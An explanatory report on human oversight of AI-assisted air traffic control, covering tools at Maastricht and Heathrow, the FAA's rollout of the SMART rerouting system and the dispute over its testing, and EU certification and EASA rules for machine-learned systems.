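# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Air Traffic Control

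## How air traffic control works and where AI enters it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and prevents more of them from reaching an airspace or runway than it can handle. People do this work with radar, radio and a good deal of software. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. In 1980 it put into service the world's first conflict alert, an automatic warning that two aircraft are about to come too close. In 2018 it began using neural networks to predict traffic. *Bridging Research and Operations* (Santurbano, 2023) describes this as the first operational use of AI in air traffic management anywhere. Human oversight here means the arrangements that let the people responsible for the traffic check the output of such software, overrule it, notice when it gets worse, and carry on without it.

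An air navigation service provider (ANSP) is an organisation that runs air traffic control in an airspace. Examples are NATS in the United Kingdom and the Maastricht centre, which belongs to the intergovernmental body EUROCONTROL. A regulator writes the safety rules for ANSPs and checks that they comply. In the European Union, this is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both runs air traffic control and regulates it, through separate arms.

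An air navigation service provider (ANSP) divides its airspace into sectors, which are blocks with horizontal and vertical limits. One controller or a pair works each sector. A control centre opens more sectors when traffic increases and merges them when it falls. The Maastricht centre, which controls airspace from 24,500 feet up, handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, including a daily record of 5,831 on 4 July (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

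News coverage often conflates air traffic controllers with traffic managers. A controller gives instructions to aircraft and keeps them separated. A traffic manager balances demand against capacity over hours and regions and does not separate individual aircraft. A controller's mistake can bring two aircraft together within a minute or two, while a traffic manager's mistake causes delays or overfills a controller's sector later in the day. The head of the company building SMART, the FAA's new AI tool for traffic managers, relied on this distinction when he insisted in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the product was not "about automating air traffic control".

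### One flight, from schedule to gate

The earliest decision about a morning flight from Hamburg to London Heathrow comes months ahead, when the airline needs a landing time at an airport that runs full. A cap limits Heathrow's total number of flights, and a slot coordinator allocates the permitted landings and take-offs each season. This allocation settles much of the day's traffic load, but no controller takes part in it.

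In the days before departure, EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which balances traffic across Europe, has to estimate a flight's route before the airline files a flight plan. Mateos (2021) notes in *Machine Learning Techniques for Seamless Traffic Demand Prediction* that weather makes the airline's choice of route hard to forecast and that the existing forecasting tool could be improved.

Flow management takes over in the last hours. Traffic managers compare the predicted number of aircraft in each sector and at each airport with the number it can handle. If fog cuts Heathrow's landing rate, they hold a Heathrow-bound aircraft at its gate in Hamburg rather than have it circle over London. According to dpa-AFX's *Air Traffic Flow Management Saved Flying Time, Fuel In The Americas*, EUROCONTROL credits a programme that anticipates weather and congestion with avoiding about 3.1 million minutes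 of delay between May and August 2026. This figure is an estimate of delays that did not happen, and it covers the whole programme, including both people and software.

Once the aircraft is on its way, a planning controller looks at it before it enters the sector and agrees an entry height with the neighbouring sector, so that fewer problems reach the tactical controller, who talks to the pilots. A European research project's *Final Project Report* puts the usual horizon for conflict aids at 20 to 30 minutes for the planning controller and 5 to 10 minutes for the tactical controller. Planning is hard at Maastricht because some 80% of its traffic is climbing or descending, by Santurbano's figures, and a climbing aircraft's height ten minutes ahead is much less certain than a cruising one's.

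The tactical controller then has to keep the flight outside the separation minimum, the smallest distance, height difference or time that the rules allow between two aircraft. In the US, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 nautical miles for ordinary en-route traffic below 60,000 feet and 3 miles near airports, provided the aircraft are close enough to the radar antenna. Controllers can instead separate aircraft by height, for which the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that. Aircraft that lack approval for the tighter spacing need 2,000 feet from 29,000 feet upward. A loss of separation occurs only when two aircraft meet neither the distance nor the height minimum.

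Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each approach each other at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would close a 5-mile gap in only 20 seconds.

Required separation changes again near the runway, because every aircraft leaves a wake of turbulent air that can roll a lighter one behind it. The en-route rules require 5 miles directly behind a "super", the heaviest class of aircraft. Once the super is at or below about 24,000 feet and slower than 250 knots, they require 6 miles if the aircraft behind it is heavy and 8 if it is small. Where wake turbulence allows, the FAA permits 2.5 miles on the last ten miles of the approach if aircraft at that airport clear the runway in 50 seconds or less on average.

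If the controller misses a conflict, a conflict alert should warn them about two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, but they still have to act. In the last half-minute or so, a separate system aboard the aircraft, which tracks nearby transponders, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots follow that instruction even if the controller has just told them the opposite, so at that point nobody on the ground decides what the aircraft does.

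At each successive stage, there is less time to check a prediction or suggestion. A traffic manager who doubts a predicted count at seven in the morning can call a colleague, but a tactical controller has perhaps a minute to question a suggested turn, with a dozen other aircraft on the frequency.

### Written rules and learned models

Engineers write rule-based software as explicit conditions. For example, MUAC's *ARGOS*, a set of slides on the Maastricht centre's planned control system, describes a rule that traffic must be free of conflict with a margin of 5 nautical miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The margin presumably grows because positions further in the future are less certain. An inspector can read that rule, challenge it, and test it with two aircraft predicted to be 7.9 miles apart in eight minutes. When such software errs, the cause is usually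 something a person could have listed beforehand, such as a margin that is too small, a case the engineers forgot, or an out-of-date flight plan treated as current.

A machine-learned predictor is built differently. Developers collect records of past flights, choose a type of model with many adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that tunes those numbers until the output fits what the aircraft did. The resulting model contains no written rule that flights from Hamburg turn north when a certain military area is active. If the model has learned this pattern, it is spread across thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually. The model's errors depend on which situations the training data covered and how the model fills the gaps between them, and nobody can list every combination of wind, closure, season and runway in advance. Developers can measure the average error on flights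 they kept out of training and search for situations where the model predicts poorly, but they cannot show that they have found them all. In 2025, Maastricht introduced a new airspace structure over the Netherlands and north-west Germany. A model trained only on earlier flights will still return predictions for this airspace, even though its training data contains no examples of aircraft using the new structure.

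This is a difference of degree, since large rule-based systems also surprise their makers: hundreds of individually sensible rules can interact badly. Even so, an inspector can start by reading the rules.

A product labelled "AI" does not necessarily use machine learning. EASA's definition, given in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also covers "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches, which include expert systems and older kinds of optimisation. Nor is a tool autonomous just because it uses machine learning. SESAR JU, the partnership that runs European air traffic research, expects in its *A.3. Automation roadmap* that simple tasks will reach high levels of automation without any AI, while complex ones will need it. The research project with the 20-minute planning aids also aimed for a function that would use trajectory prediction to resolve conflicts by adjusting aircraft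 timing, with no active controller involvement. An overseer therefore has to establish both how a tool was built and how much it does before a person steps in. EASA's levels of AI, from 0 to 3, grade only the second.

### Tools in use and on trial

Most machine-learning tools already in service work on the longer time scales of air traffic control. NATS's *Machine learning, Artificial Intelligence and air traffic management* (2018) describes a forecast that staff at its Swanwick centre have received every week since March 2017. It estimates how likely certain safety events are in London's airspace, such as an aircraft leaving its assigned height, based on links that algorithms found between past events and traffic, weather or runway direction. Controllers don't use the forecast to separate aircraft; at most, it helps supervisors decide which weeks to watch more closely.

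Maastricht's predictor is part of a planning tool called iFMP, which flow managers use to test scenarios such as a military area opening or two sectors merging. Belkoura (2021) writes in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* that the machine-learning component is meant to predict a flight's actual path more accurately than its filed plan does, up to six hours before it enters Maastricht's airspace. This should improve forecasts of how many aircraft each sector will hold. Machine learning is also used to estimate take-off times and whether a flight will skip a sector. The German provider DFS has used iFMP at its Karlsruhe centre since 2023.

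A neural network includes the Hamburg flight in its traffic predictions before takeoff, but controllers never see those predictions. If the predicted counts are too low, the flow manager opens too few sectors, and some hours later this can increase the workload of a controller responsible for safety, who has more aircraft to handle than anyone planned.

Automation of controllers' own work has been more cautious. Until 2024, the software at Maastricht flagged conflicts and left controllers to solve them. In March 2024 the centre launched LORD, which helps controllers choose a solution and is based on work by Clark Borst and others at TU Delft. It is unclear whether any part of LORD is machine-learned. ARGOS would go much further. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned system that proposes the best conflict-free solutions and carries them out by itself under certain conditions,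 such as night traffic. In 2023 it was still in development, and Santurbano said its core was equations of motion, with learned aircraft speeds as a possible addition. ARGOS would therefore be highly autonomous but use little machine learning.

Research projects are testing more ambitious ways to divide work between controllers and AI. The German Aerospace Center, DLR, built a "digital controller" that takes over selected tasks and agrees with its human partner on who does what. According to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DLR reports that these mixed teams handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's present maximum. The tests were run in simulation, where a missed conflict endangers no one, so the result supports further trials but does not yet justify raising a sector's limit. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical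 air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) reports on another tool at the validation stage.

Arrival spacing at Heathrow probably should not be classified as AI, although it often is. Controllers used to keep a fixed distance between arrivals. If that distance is 4 miles and aircraft cross the ground at 140 knots, one passes every 103 seconds. If the headwind rises by 30 knots, the same 4 miles takes 131 seconds, and the runway handles about a fifth fewer landings. Time-based separation, in use at Heathrow since 2015, keeps the time constant and shortens the distance, in this case to about 3.1 miles. The safety argument is that a strong headwind also clears the wake sooner. NATS (2025) says the change cut headwind delays by more than 60%.

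In December 2024 NATS added Pairwise separation, which replaces six wake categories with individual values for particular aircraft types. NATS's *Pairwise Separation* gives the number of leader-and-follower combinations as about 10,000. The values are in a table, so an engineer can look up any entry and ask where it came from. NATS calls the model "data-driven" but does not describe it as machine-learned. NATS found that peak morning landings rose from 39.32 to 40.57 an hour and average arrival delay fell from 5.55 to 4.46 minutes between January to May 2024 and the same months of 2025. It acknowledges that many factors affect such results, and a before-and-after comparison at one airport cannot separate them.

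Other organisations are building the same function with machine learning. EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* presents COAST, a service that gives an airport spacing models trained on its own weather and flight records. EASA treats time-based separation as one of its machine-learning use cases. *Enhancing final approach management with AI*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research-results service, reports that a model from the ORCI research project predicts distances with an average error of about 0.4 nautical miles. Controllers told the project team that this was a good starting point. The error is 16% of a 2.5-mile minimum, and the average doesn't show the size of the worst errors, which are the ones that would matter.

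AI can also enter air traffic control through camera-based digital towers and speech recognition. A digital tower replaces the tower window with cameras and screens. This doesn't require machine learning, which comes in when software labels what the cameras show or advises the controller. SESAR JU's *AI Factsheet* lists a research project on a "trustworthy intelligent system" for such towers. Speech recognition, which relies on machine learning, could compare a pilot's read-back (the spoken repetition of an instruction) with what the controller said. SESAR JU has funded speech recognition research through MALORCA, a project to develop speech models for controller assistance in general. Both projects are research efforts, and neither listing is evidence of a tool in daily use.

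| Tool | Time scale | Operator and user | Status | Machine-learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-event forecast | A week | NATS; Swanwick staff | Introduced 2017; latest account 2018 | Yes |
| Traffic prediction in iFMP | Up to 6 hours | Maastricht; flow managers | In use since 2018; latest account 2023 | Yes |
| LORD | Minutes | Maastricht; controllers | In use since March 2024 | Unclear |
| ARGOS | Minutes | Maastricht; controllers | In development in 2023 | Mostly written rules and equations |
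| DLR's digital controller | Minutes | DLR; controllers in trials | Simulation only, 2026 | Described as AI |
| Time-based and Pairwise spacing | Final approach | NATS at Heathrow; approach controllers | In use, 2026 | Not described as such |
| ORCI | Final approach | Research team; controllers | Heading for simulator trials | Yes |
| Conflict alert | About two minutes | ANSPs; controllers | In use since 1980 | Traditionally no |

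### The parts of oversight

The people responsible for the Hamburg flight cannot rely on a single check, because the tools fail in different ways and at different speeds. One check is to have a person accept, change or reject what the software suggests. This works best when the person has time to think and some independent information, but it doesn't cover predictions that feed into a sector count without anyone seeing them.

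Counting incidents catches some of what review misses, but slowly. Maastricht recorded no significant safety events in 2025 across more than 1.8 million flights. With serious events this rare, a tool could get noticeably worse for months before their count rose. Overseers therefore need measures that reveal problems sooner. Alerts are one, as long as controllers still respond to them after a run of false ones. Workload is another, since a controller close to the limit has no attention left to check a machine. A third is the model's accuracy, compared week by week with what the aircraft did. This is how an ANSP would notice drift, which is a loss of accuracy because traffic, weather, procedures or data have changed since training.

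Traffic limits determine the margin for error. A tool that makes spacing more exact can be used to improve punctuality, add flights or widen the safety margin, and somebody has to choose among these. Controllers also need a fallback that they have practised and that can handle the traffic already in the air when the system fails. If a centre accepts 25% more aircraft because a digital assistant helps to handle them, its controllers will have to manage that extra traffic without the assistant when it fails.

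## The FAA's SMART system and its chain of human review

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is software that forecasts congestion for the FAA and suggests new routes or times for the flights involved. The FAA began using it around Washington in September 2026 and seven weeks later extended it to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The software cannot send instructions to aircraft. FAA specialists in Washington review each suggestion first, followed by the national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, and then the managers of the local facility, who may refuse it. The FAA's public case for the tool depends largely on these reviewers, so it matters what they can check and how long they have.

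### What goes in and what comes out

SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the developer, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), told KUNR that they also cover turbulence, winds and runway closures. The software uses this data to estimate how much traffic is heading for each part of the air traffic system, how much that part can handle, and where a bottleneck will form. It then recommends a different route or departure time for some flights. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the software updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change during the day.

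The FAA says that SMART finds "potential conflicts before they occur". The agency mostly seems to use "conflicts" to mean too many flights wanting the same airspace or runway at the same time, not two aircraft about to lose separation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blurred the two meanings in April, when Travel Tomorrow quoted him on software that would let a controller adjust a flight path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, instead of 15 minutes. An aircraft flying at 450 knots that runs two minutes late is 15 nautical miles from its predicted position, three times the usual en route separation minimum. A two-hour forecast can therefore show that a sector will be crowded but can't reliably show which two aircraft will come too close to each other.

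As Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, SMART uses machine learning to make predictions and is not a generative model like those behind chatbots. Some members of Congress have worried that it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That word better describes a chatbot inventing a fact, but a forecast can be just as wrong. For example, SMART might predict 14 aircraft in a sector, a number that looks normal beforehand, and 19 might turn up.

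Controller staffing is probably the hardest input to get right. A centre that is short of controllers has to merge sectors and can take less traffic, so it makes sense for the software to steer flights elsewhere. But if the staffing data still include a controller who went home sick at noon, SMART will overestimate the centre's capacity and may send it more flights than it can handle. A manager in the building would know about the absence, but a specialist in Washington might not.

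Weather raises a different problem because SMART can be less cautious than the older system. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) that the older system would often rule out a route that SMART, with better weather information, shows to be usable. The flight saves time if SMART's forecast is right. But if the forecast is wrong, the crew meets a storm that the older system would have kept it away from and has to ask a controller for a way around, perhaps while several other crews are asking for the same thing.

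ASI is also supplying Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the data platform underneath SMART. The FAA's press release on the contract, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes FMDS as the new backbone of the Command Center and SMART as an enhancement within it. FMDS estimates traffic and capacity from flight plans, schedules and live aircraft positions. It will replace the ageing Traffic Flow Management System, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

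This replacement could weaken the review. While the old system is running, a traffic manager who doubts a SMART forecast can presumably compare it with a forecast from separate software. Once FMDS takes over, one company's platform will supply both the recommendation and much of the information staff use to check it. An error in the shared data would then appear in both, so comparing them would not reveal it.

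### One reroute, reviewer by reviewer

Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that the FAA's examples include a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, but it gives no further detail. Suppose storms lay across the usual route for such a flight and SMART found a quicker way past them.

FAA specialists at a SMART operations centre in Washington would see the suggestion first. The FAA and the Department of Transportation built the centre with ASI, and Davis reports that it is staffed around the clock. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, writes that the specialists analyse the system's data and forward recommendations to Warrenton. Because they work with SMART all day, they should be the best at catching technical faults, such as a weather feed that stopped an hour ago or an airport capacity that doesn't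 match the runway in use. However, they see Tampa and Dallas largely through the same data as the software, so they have little reason to question a wrong number that looks normal.

Staff at the Command Center review the new route next. They balance traffic across the whole country, so they can check whether the route fits with their other plans. For example, the route might take the Dallas flight into airspace where they have just sent 30 other flights to avoid a different storm.

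The Command Center then passes the suggestion to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on it, according to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that local controllers decide, but Ryan agrees with Pope, and the FAA, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, says "local leadership" can accept or decline a suggestion. The difference matters because a manager can study a reroute without also having to keep aircraft separated.

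Local managers can also check for things that may not appear in the data, such as a faulty radio or a trainee working the busiest sector. A flight from Tampa to Dallas crosses more than one centre's airspace, so more than one manager may have to agree. Neither Pope nor Ryan explains what happens if the first manager accepts and the second refuses.

The airline makes the final decision before a route changes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the FAA sends accepted reroutes to airlines, which can also reject them. A flight dispatcher at the airline handles the request. Dispatchers plan flights together with the pilots and can check whether the aircraft has enough fuel for the new route. This check may be less independent at some airlines. Alaska Airlines and several others already use Flyways AI, an ASI product for dispatchers that resembles SMART, so their dispatchers could be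 using one ASI product to check another.

If every reviewer misses a bad suggestion, the controllers along the route still keep the flight separated from other traffic. For them, the result would be a crowded sector or a crew asking to avoid a storm.

None of these accounts gives a time limit for any of the reviewers. The time available must depend on how far ahead the change is planned, and the FAA talks of planning "hours, days and even weeks ahead". A reviewer can spend an afternoon on next week's schedule, but a reroute around a storm is more urgent. If SMART proposes the reroute two hours ahead and the four reviewing parties share the time equally, each gets half an hour at most, because the airline also has to prepare a new flight plan. A longer review isn't necessarily safer, since a reroute that gets final approval after 90 minutes may be based on a weather forecast that is 90 minutes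 old.

The number of suggestions also matters. On 4 November, facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%, according to figures that Delta Air Lines gave The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Local managers can probably handle 58 in a day, even if storms bunch them together. The reviewers in Washington and Warrenton have a harder job because they cover the whole country. If the areas of all 22 centres each generated as many suggestions as Atlanta's did that day, the national reviewers would face 1,276 a day, or nearly one a minute around the clock. The real average should be well below that, since Atlanta is an exceptionally busy hub and the weather that day was bad enough to require reroutes. Still, national expansion adds much more work at the first two steps than at the third, and Davis does not say how many specialists are on shift.

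Delta's count also shows that someone recorded whether facilities accepted or refused suggestions, at least on that day. The FAA's headline figures cover reroutes, minutes and fuel but not refusals. Delta did not give the reasons for the eight refusals, which would be more useful than the total. If managers refused because they were short of staff, SMART's staffing data may need attention. If they distrusted the weather forecast, the fault may lie in the model. If they were too busy to consider the suggestions, the refusals are weak evidence about the tool's accuracy.

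The 86% also leaves out any suggestions that the specialists in Washington and the staff in Warrenton had already rejected. If they rejected half of SMART's suggestions, the local managers were judging a carefully selected set, but if they forwarded nearly everything, the first two reviews added little. An overseer would need the number of rejections at every step, and the reasons for them, to tell which happened.

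### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA introduced SMART sooner than people had expected in the spring. In April, Travel Tomorrow reported that a first version would arrive in 2027, and Duffy said that three companies were working on the software. By 16 June the date had moved up to September. Steve Fulton, a senior FAA adviser, promised a "bounded introduction" covering only traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The FAA had not yet named a supplier or defined key functions of the software.

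The FAA announced six days later that it had chosen ASI for a contract covering both FMDS and SMART. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reports that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, or about $73 million a year. ASI could build on dispatch software that airlines were already using. Even so, only 13 weeks passed between the award and the first live use.

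The FAA began limited SMART operations around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports on 21 September. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* describes a plan to start by rescheduling flights that bad weather had cancelled. But at the launch, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advice to the Command Center. Reviewers may have hours to check a new departure time for a cancelled flight, since the plane is on the ground, but they can have much less time to check a change to a flight path.

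At the same event, Duffy said passengers might not notice a difference by Christmas. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* quotes him as adding, "We slow roll this." The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and announced the expansion to all 22 centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch.

With that announcement, the FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. The total is about 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons, from fewer than four reroutes a day. Pope places all 180 in the Washington area, while Guy gave The Atlanta Journal-Constitution a national total of more than 200. The two figures are barely compatible, since adding the 29 Delta flights that accepted reroutes in Atlanta on 4 November to the 180 already makes 209. By either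 count, the agency took SMART nationwide after a fairly small number of reroutes. A few hundred successful reroutes can show that the process works on ordinary days, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

### The dispute over testing and training

Objections began on launch day. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend SMART immediately. In a statement in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he said he had just learned that controllers had neither helped design the system nor been trained on it before local airports adopted it. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford later eased some of Beyer's worries. Even so, he helped lead a letter a week later asking for a pause.

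More than two dozen lawmakers signed that letter, dated 9 October and reported by Shepardson on 13 October. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff to use the tool. They asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages, and who would be responsible if one of its recommendations contributed to an incident, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they also cited several sources who said frontline safety workers had heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all.

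On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate both SMART and FMDS. They asked why the FAA had chosen to start in the crowded airspace around the capital instead of somewhere simpler, whether it had set measurable standards for safety and reliability, and how it would keep monitoring the system against those standards.

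The October letter refers to a 90-day evaluation, which would have run until about 20 December. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 40 days before that, and Ryan and Pope both point out that its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. According to Davis, officials say that phased operational tests, staff training and assessments came before the expansion beyond Washington. This may well be true, but without the results, or the standard they had to meet, nobody outside the agency can judge whether 50 days was enough.

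The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, was more guarded than the lawmakers. It said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on controllers. It did not ask the FAA to withdraw the tool. The Professional Airline Flight Control Association, a dispatchers' union, is also waiting for evidence. Jim Starnes, its director of government affairs, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the tool was new and that "we don't know yet".

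Airlines had more influence and are more enthusiastic. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes a statement from Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, that his company was "actively engaged in the development process". So companies that gain from shorter flights helped shape SMART, while the union representing the controllers who handle the rerouted traffic did not. The FAA could fairly answer that SMART is for traffic managers, not controllers. But controllers work the sectors where the rerouted flights end up, and they would be among the first to notice if the tool kept sending traffic to the wrong place.

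The FAA and ASI answer most criticism by saying that people make the decisions and controllers still keep aircraft apart. Buckendorf told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision", and Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, doubts that SMART will solve bigger problems such as the shortage of controllers, but he agrees that it won't replace people. The FAA and ASI's response is a good answer to anyone who fears that software is directing aircraft. But managers can refuse a bad reroute only if they recognise it, and the lawmakers were mainly asking whether the FAA had tested SMART's advice and trained the people who receive it.

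A better argument for the FAA is that a planning tool can do only limited harm. A poor suggestion will usually waste time or fuel, and FedScoop reported at the launch that SMART was meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. In its own fact sheet, however, the FAA says that controllers remain responsible for separation and that SMART "helps them do that". If SMART can make controllers' work safer by keeping sectors from overfilling, mistakes that overfill sectors can make it more dangerous. That is a reason to publish the safety evaluation, especially since the FAA is "regulating itself", as former FAA safety official Tom Lintner put it in NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026).

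Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They said they still had no substantive information proving that the agency had properly validated SMART before the expansion, and asked for the validation data and backup arrangements by 30 November. Their letter also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, though the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

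The letter also pointed to reports of possible FAA reprisals against staff who had warned that such a fast rollout was unsafe. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The reports remain unproven, but such reprisals would undermine the review chain, because a local manager who expects to be punished for criticising SMART has a reason to accept its suggestions.

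## What must be shown before and after an AI tool goes live

An ANSP in the European Union must give written answers to questions like those the lawmakers asked about SMART whenever it changes its operational software, with or without AI. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the main set of safety rules for ANSPs, requires this. The regulation contains nothing specific to machine learning, so EASA is writing supplementary requirements.

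### One software change, step by step

Suppose a control centre wants to give its tactical controllers a machine-learning tool that suggests a heading when two aircraft are on course to come too close.

The centre starts by describing the change and notifying its regulator. Regulation 2017/373 treats equipment, procedures and people as one "functional system", so the description must cover the software, how controllers will use its suggestions, which radar and weather data feed the tool, how the centre will switch over from the old arrangement, and how the sector will run when the tool is off. The centre must also notify any neighbouring provider affected by the change.

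Next, the centre identifies hazards. The tool might suggest a heading that solves one conflict and creates another, or suggest a heading too late for anyone to check it. It might also suggest nothing, and a controller who has come to expect a suggestion may take its absence to mean there is no conflict.

The centre then sets safety criteria, which must be specific and verifiable. Normally, meeting them must show that the system will be at least as safe after the change as before. The regulation allows a temporary loss of safety if a later improvement will offset it, and a permanent loss if the provider can justify it by other benefits.

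One criterion is that losses of separation must not increase, but they are too rare to show quickly whether the rate has changed. A centre that averages six a year will have nine or more in roughly 15% of years by chance. The regulation therefore also accepts measures that relate to risk, such as how often a suggested heading would leave less than 7 miles between two aircraft. The centre would get results from this measure within weeks, but it would have to justify its link to actual danger.

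Providing evidence is the hardest step for a learned model. The centre has to argue, with sufficient confidence, that the system will meet the criteria and continue to meet them. For conventional software, much of this confidence comes from tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, list this traceability among the assumptions of current certification that do not hold for machine learning. For the heading tool, the centre has to rely instead on tests, and on showing that the tests resemble the traffic the tool will handle.

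The regulator then decides whether to review the safety argument. It must do so if the possible consequences are severe enough and the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A centre's first machine-learned heading tool should easily meet these conditions, and the centre could not use it until the regulator approved the argument. A new version of a traffic predictor might not meet them. The centre would then put it into service under change procedures that the regulator had approved in advance, and possibly nobody outside the centre would read the argument. Selective review is defensible because centres change their software constantly, and a regulator that reviewed every argument could not review most of them thoroughly. But it also means that a tool can be in lawful use in Europe without a regulator having examined it.

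Finally, the centre has to monitor the tool in service, using criteria it set in the safety assessment. Retraining the model changes the functional system again, so the centre would need to repeat the process, though it could reuse much of the earlier evidence.

Organisations that support air traffic control without providing it, such as EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, only have to show that their service behaves as specified. The air traffic providers that use the service argue that the result is safe. A congestion forecast could meet its specified accuracy and still be too inaccurate for a particular centre, so somebody there has to check whether the specified accuracy is enough for that centre.

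### Certifying the equipment

Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 adds a check on the equipment itself, and its strictness depends on what the equipment does. EASA must certify equipment that supports controller-pilot communication, aircraft separation or collision prevention. For other communication, navigation and surveillance equipment, such as radars, an approved design organisation declares that the design complies. Most other equipment, including flow management tools, needs only a statement of compliance, which the ANSP can issue itself. A companion law, Regulation 2023/1769, governs the approval of companies that design or make the equipment, as EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) explains.

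The heading tool would therefore probably need an EASA certificate, while a traffic manager's congestion forecast would need a statement. This fits the risk, since an error in the heading tool can endanger an aircraft sooner than an error in the forecast. The centre would still need its own safety argument for a certified tool, because a tool might perform well in level cruise traffic and badly at Maastricht, where most flights are climbing or descending.

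### EASA's levels of AI

EASA grades AI systems by how much of the decision they take over from people. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA divides each of the upper three levels in two, and SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* counts those halves as six levels. The examples below apply EASA's definitions to tools that EASA may not have classified.

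| Level | What the AI does | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that labels archived radar tracks for a research database |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation (1A) or choose what to do (1B) | Predicted sector counts in iFMP (1A); the heading tool (1B) |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it and can override it | A system that resolves conflicts at night while a controller watches |
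| 3 | Operates with limited human intervention (3A) or none (3B) | A quiet sector run by software that alerts a remote controller when it needs help (3A) |

The Level 2 example resembles the plans for ARGOS, but ARGOS may not count as AI, depending on how EUROCONTROL builds it. EASA's definition of AI is broad but excludes traditional programs in which engineers wrote every rule by hand, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest guidance. The AI guidance could therefore exclude a program that issues clearances by itself but cover a learned forecast that only a flow manager sees. Both would still have to go through the change process.

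The levels also do not measure danger. A Level 1 tool can suggest a turn into another aircraft's path, and a busy controller may accept it. EASA rates danger on a separate scale, the software assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could cause and therefore determines how much evidence the developer must supply.

EASA is considering requiring less of that evidence in some cases. mefby describes a proposal to lower the assurance level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. There is a fair argument for this, because if a tool prevents ten incidents and causes one, rules based only on the incident it causes will keep a useful tool out of service. But the developer has to estimate the benefit before anyone has used the tool, and an overly optimistic estimate would reduce the scrutiny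 that might have revealed the error.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's requirements are in two documents, neither of them binding yet. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, gives broader guidance. EASA (2026) says this issue adds symbolic AI, Level 3 AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The comment period for Issue 3 closed on 12 August.

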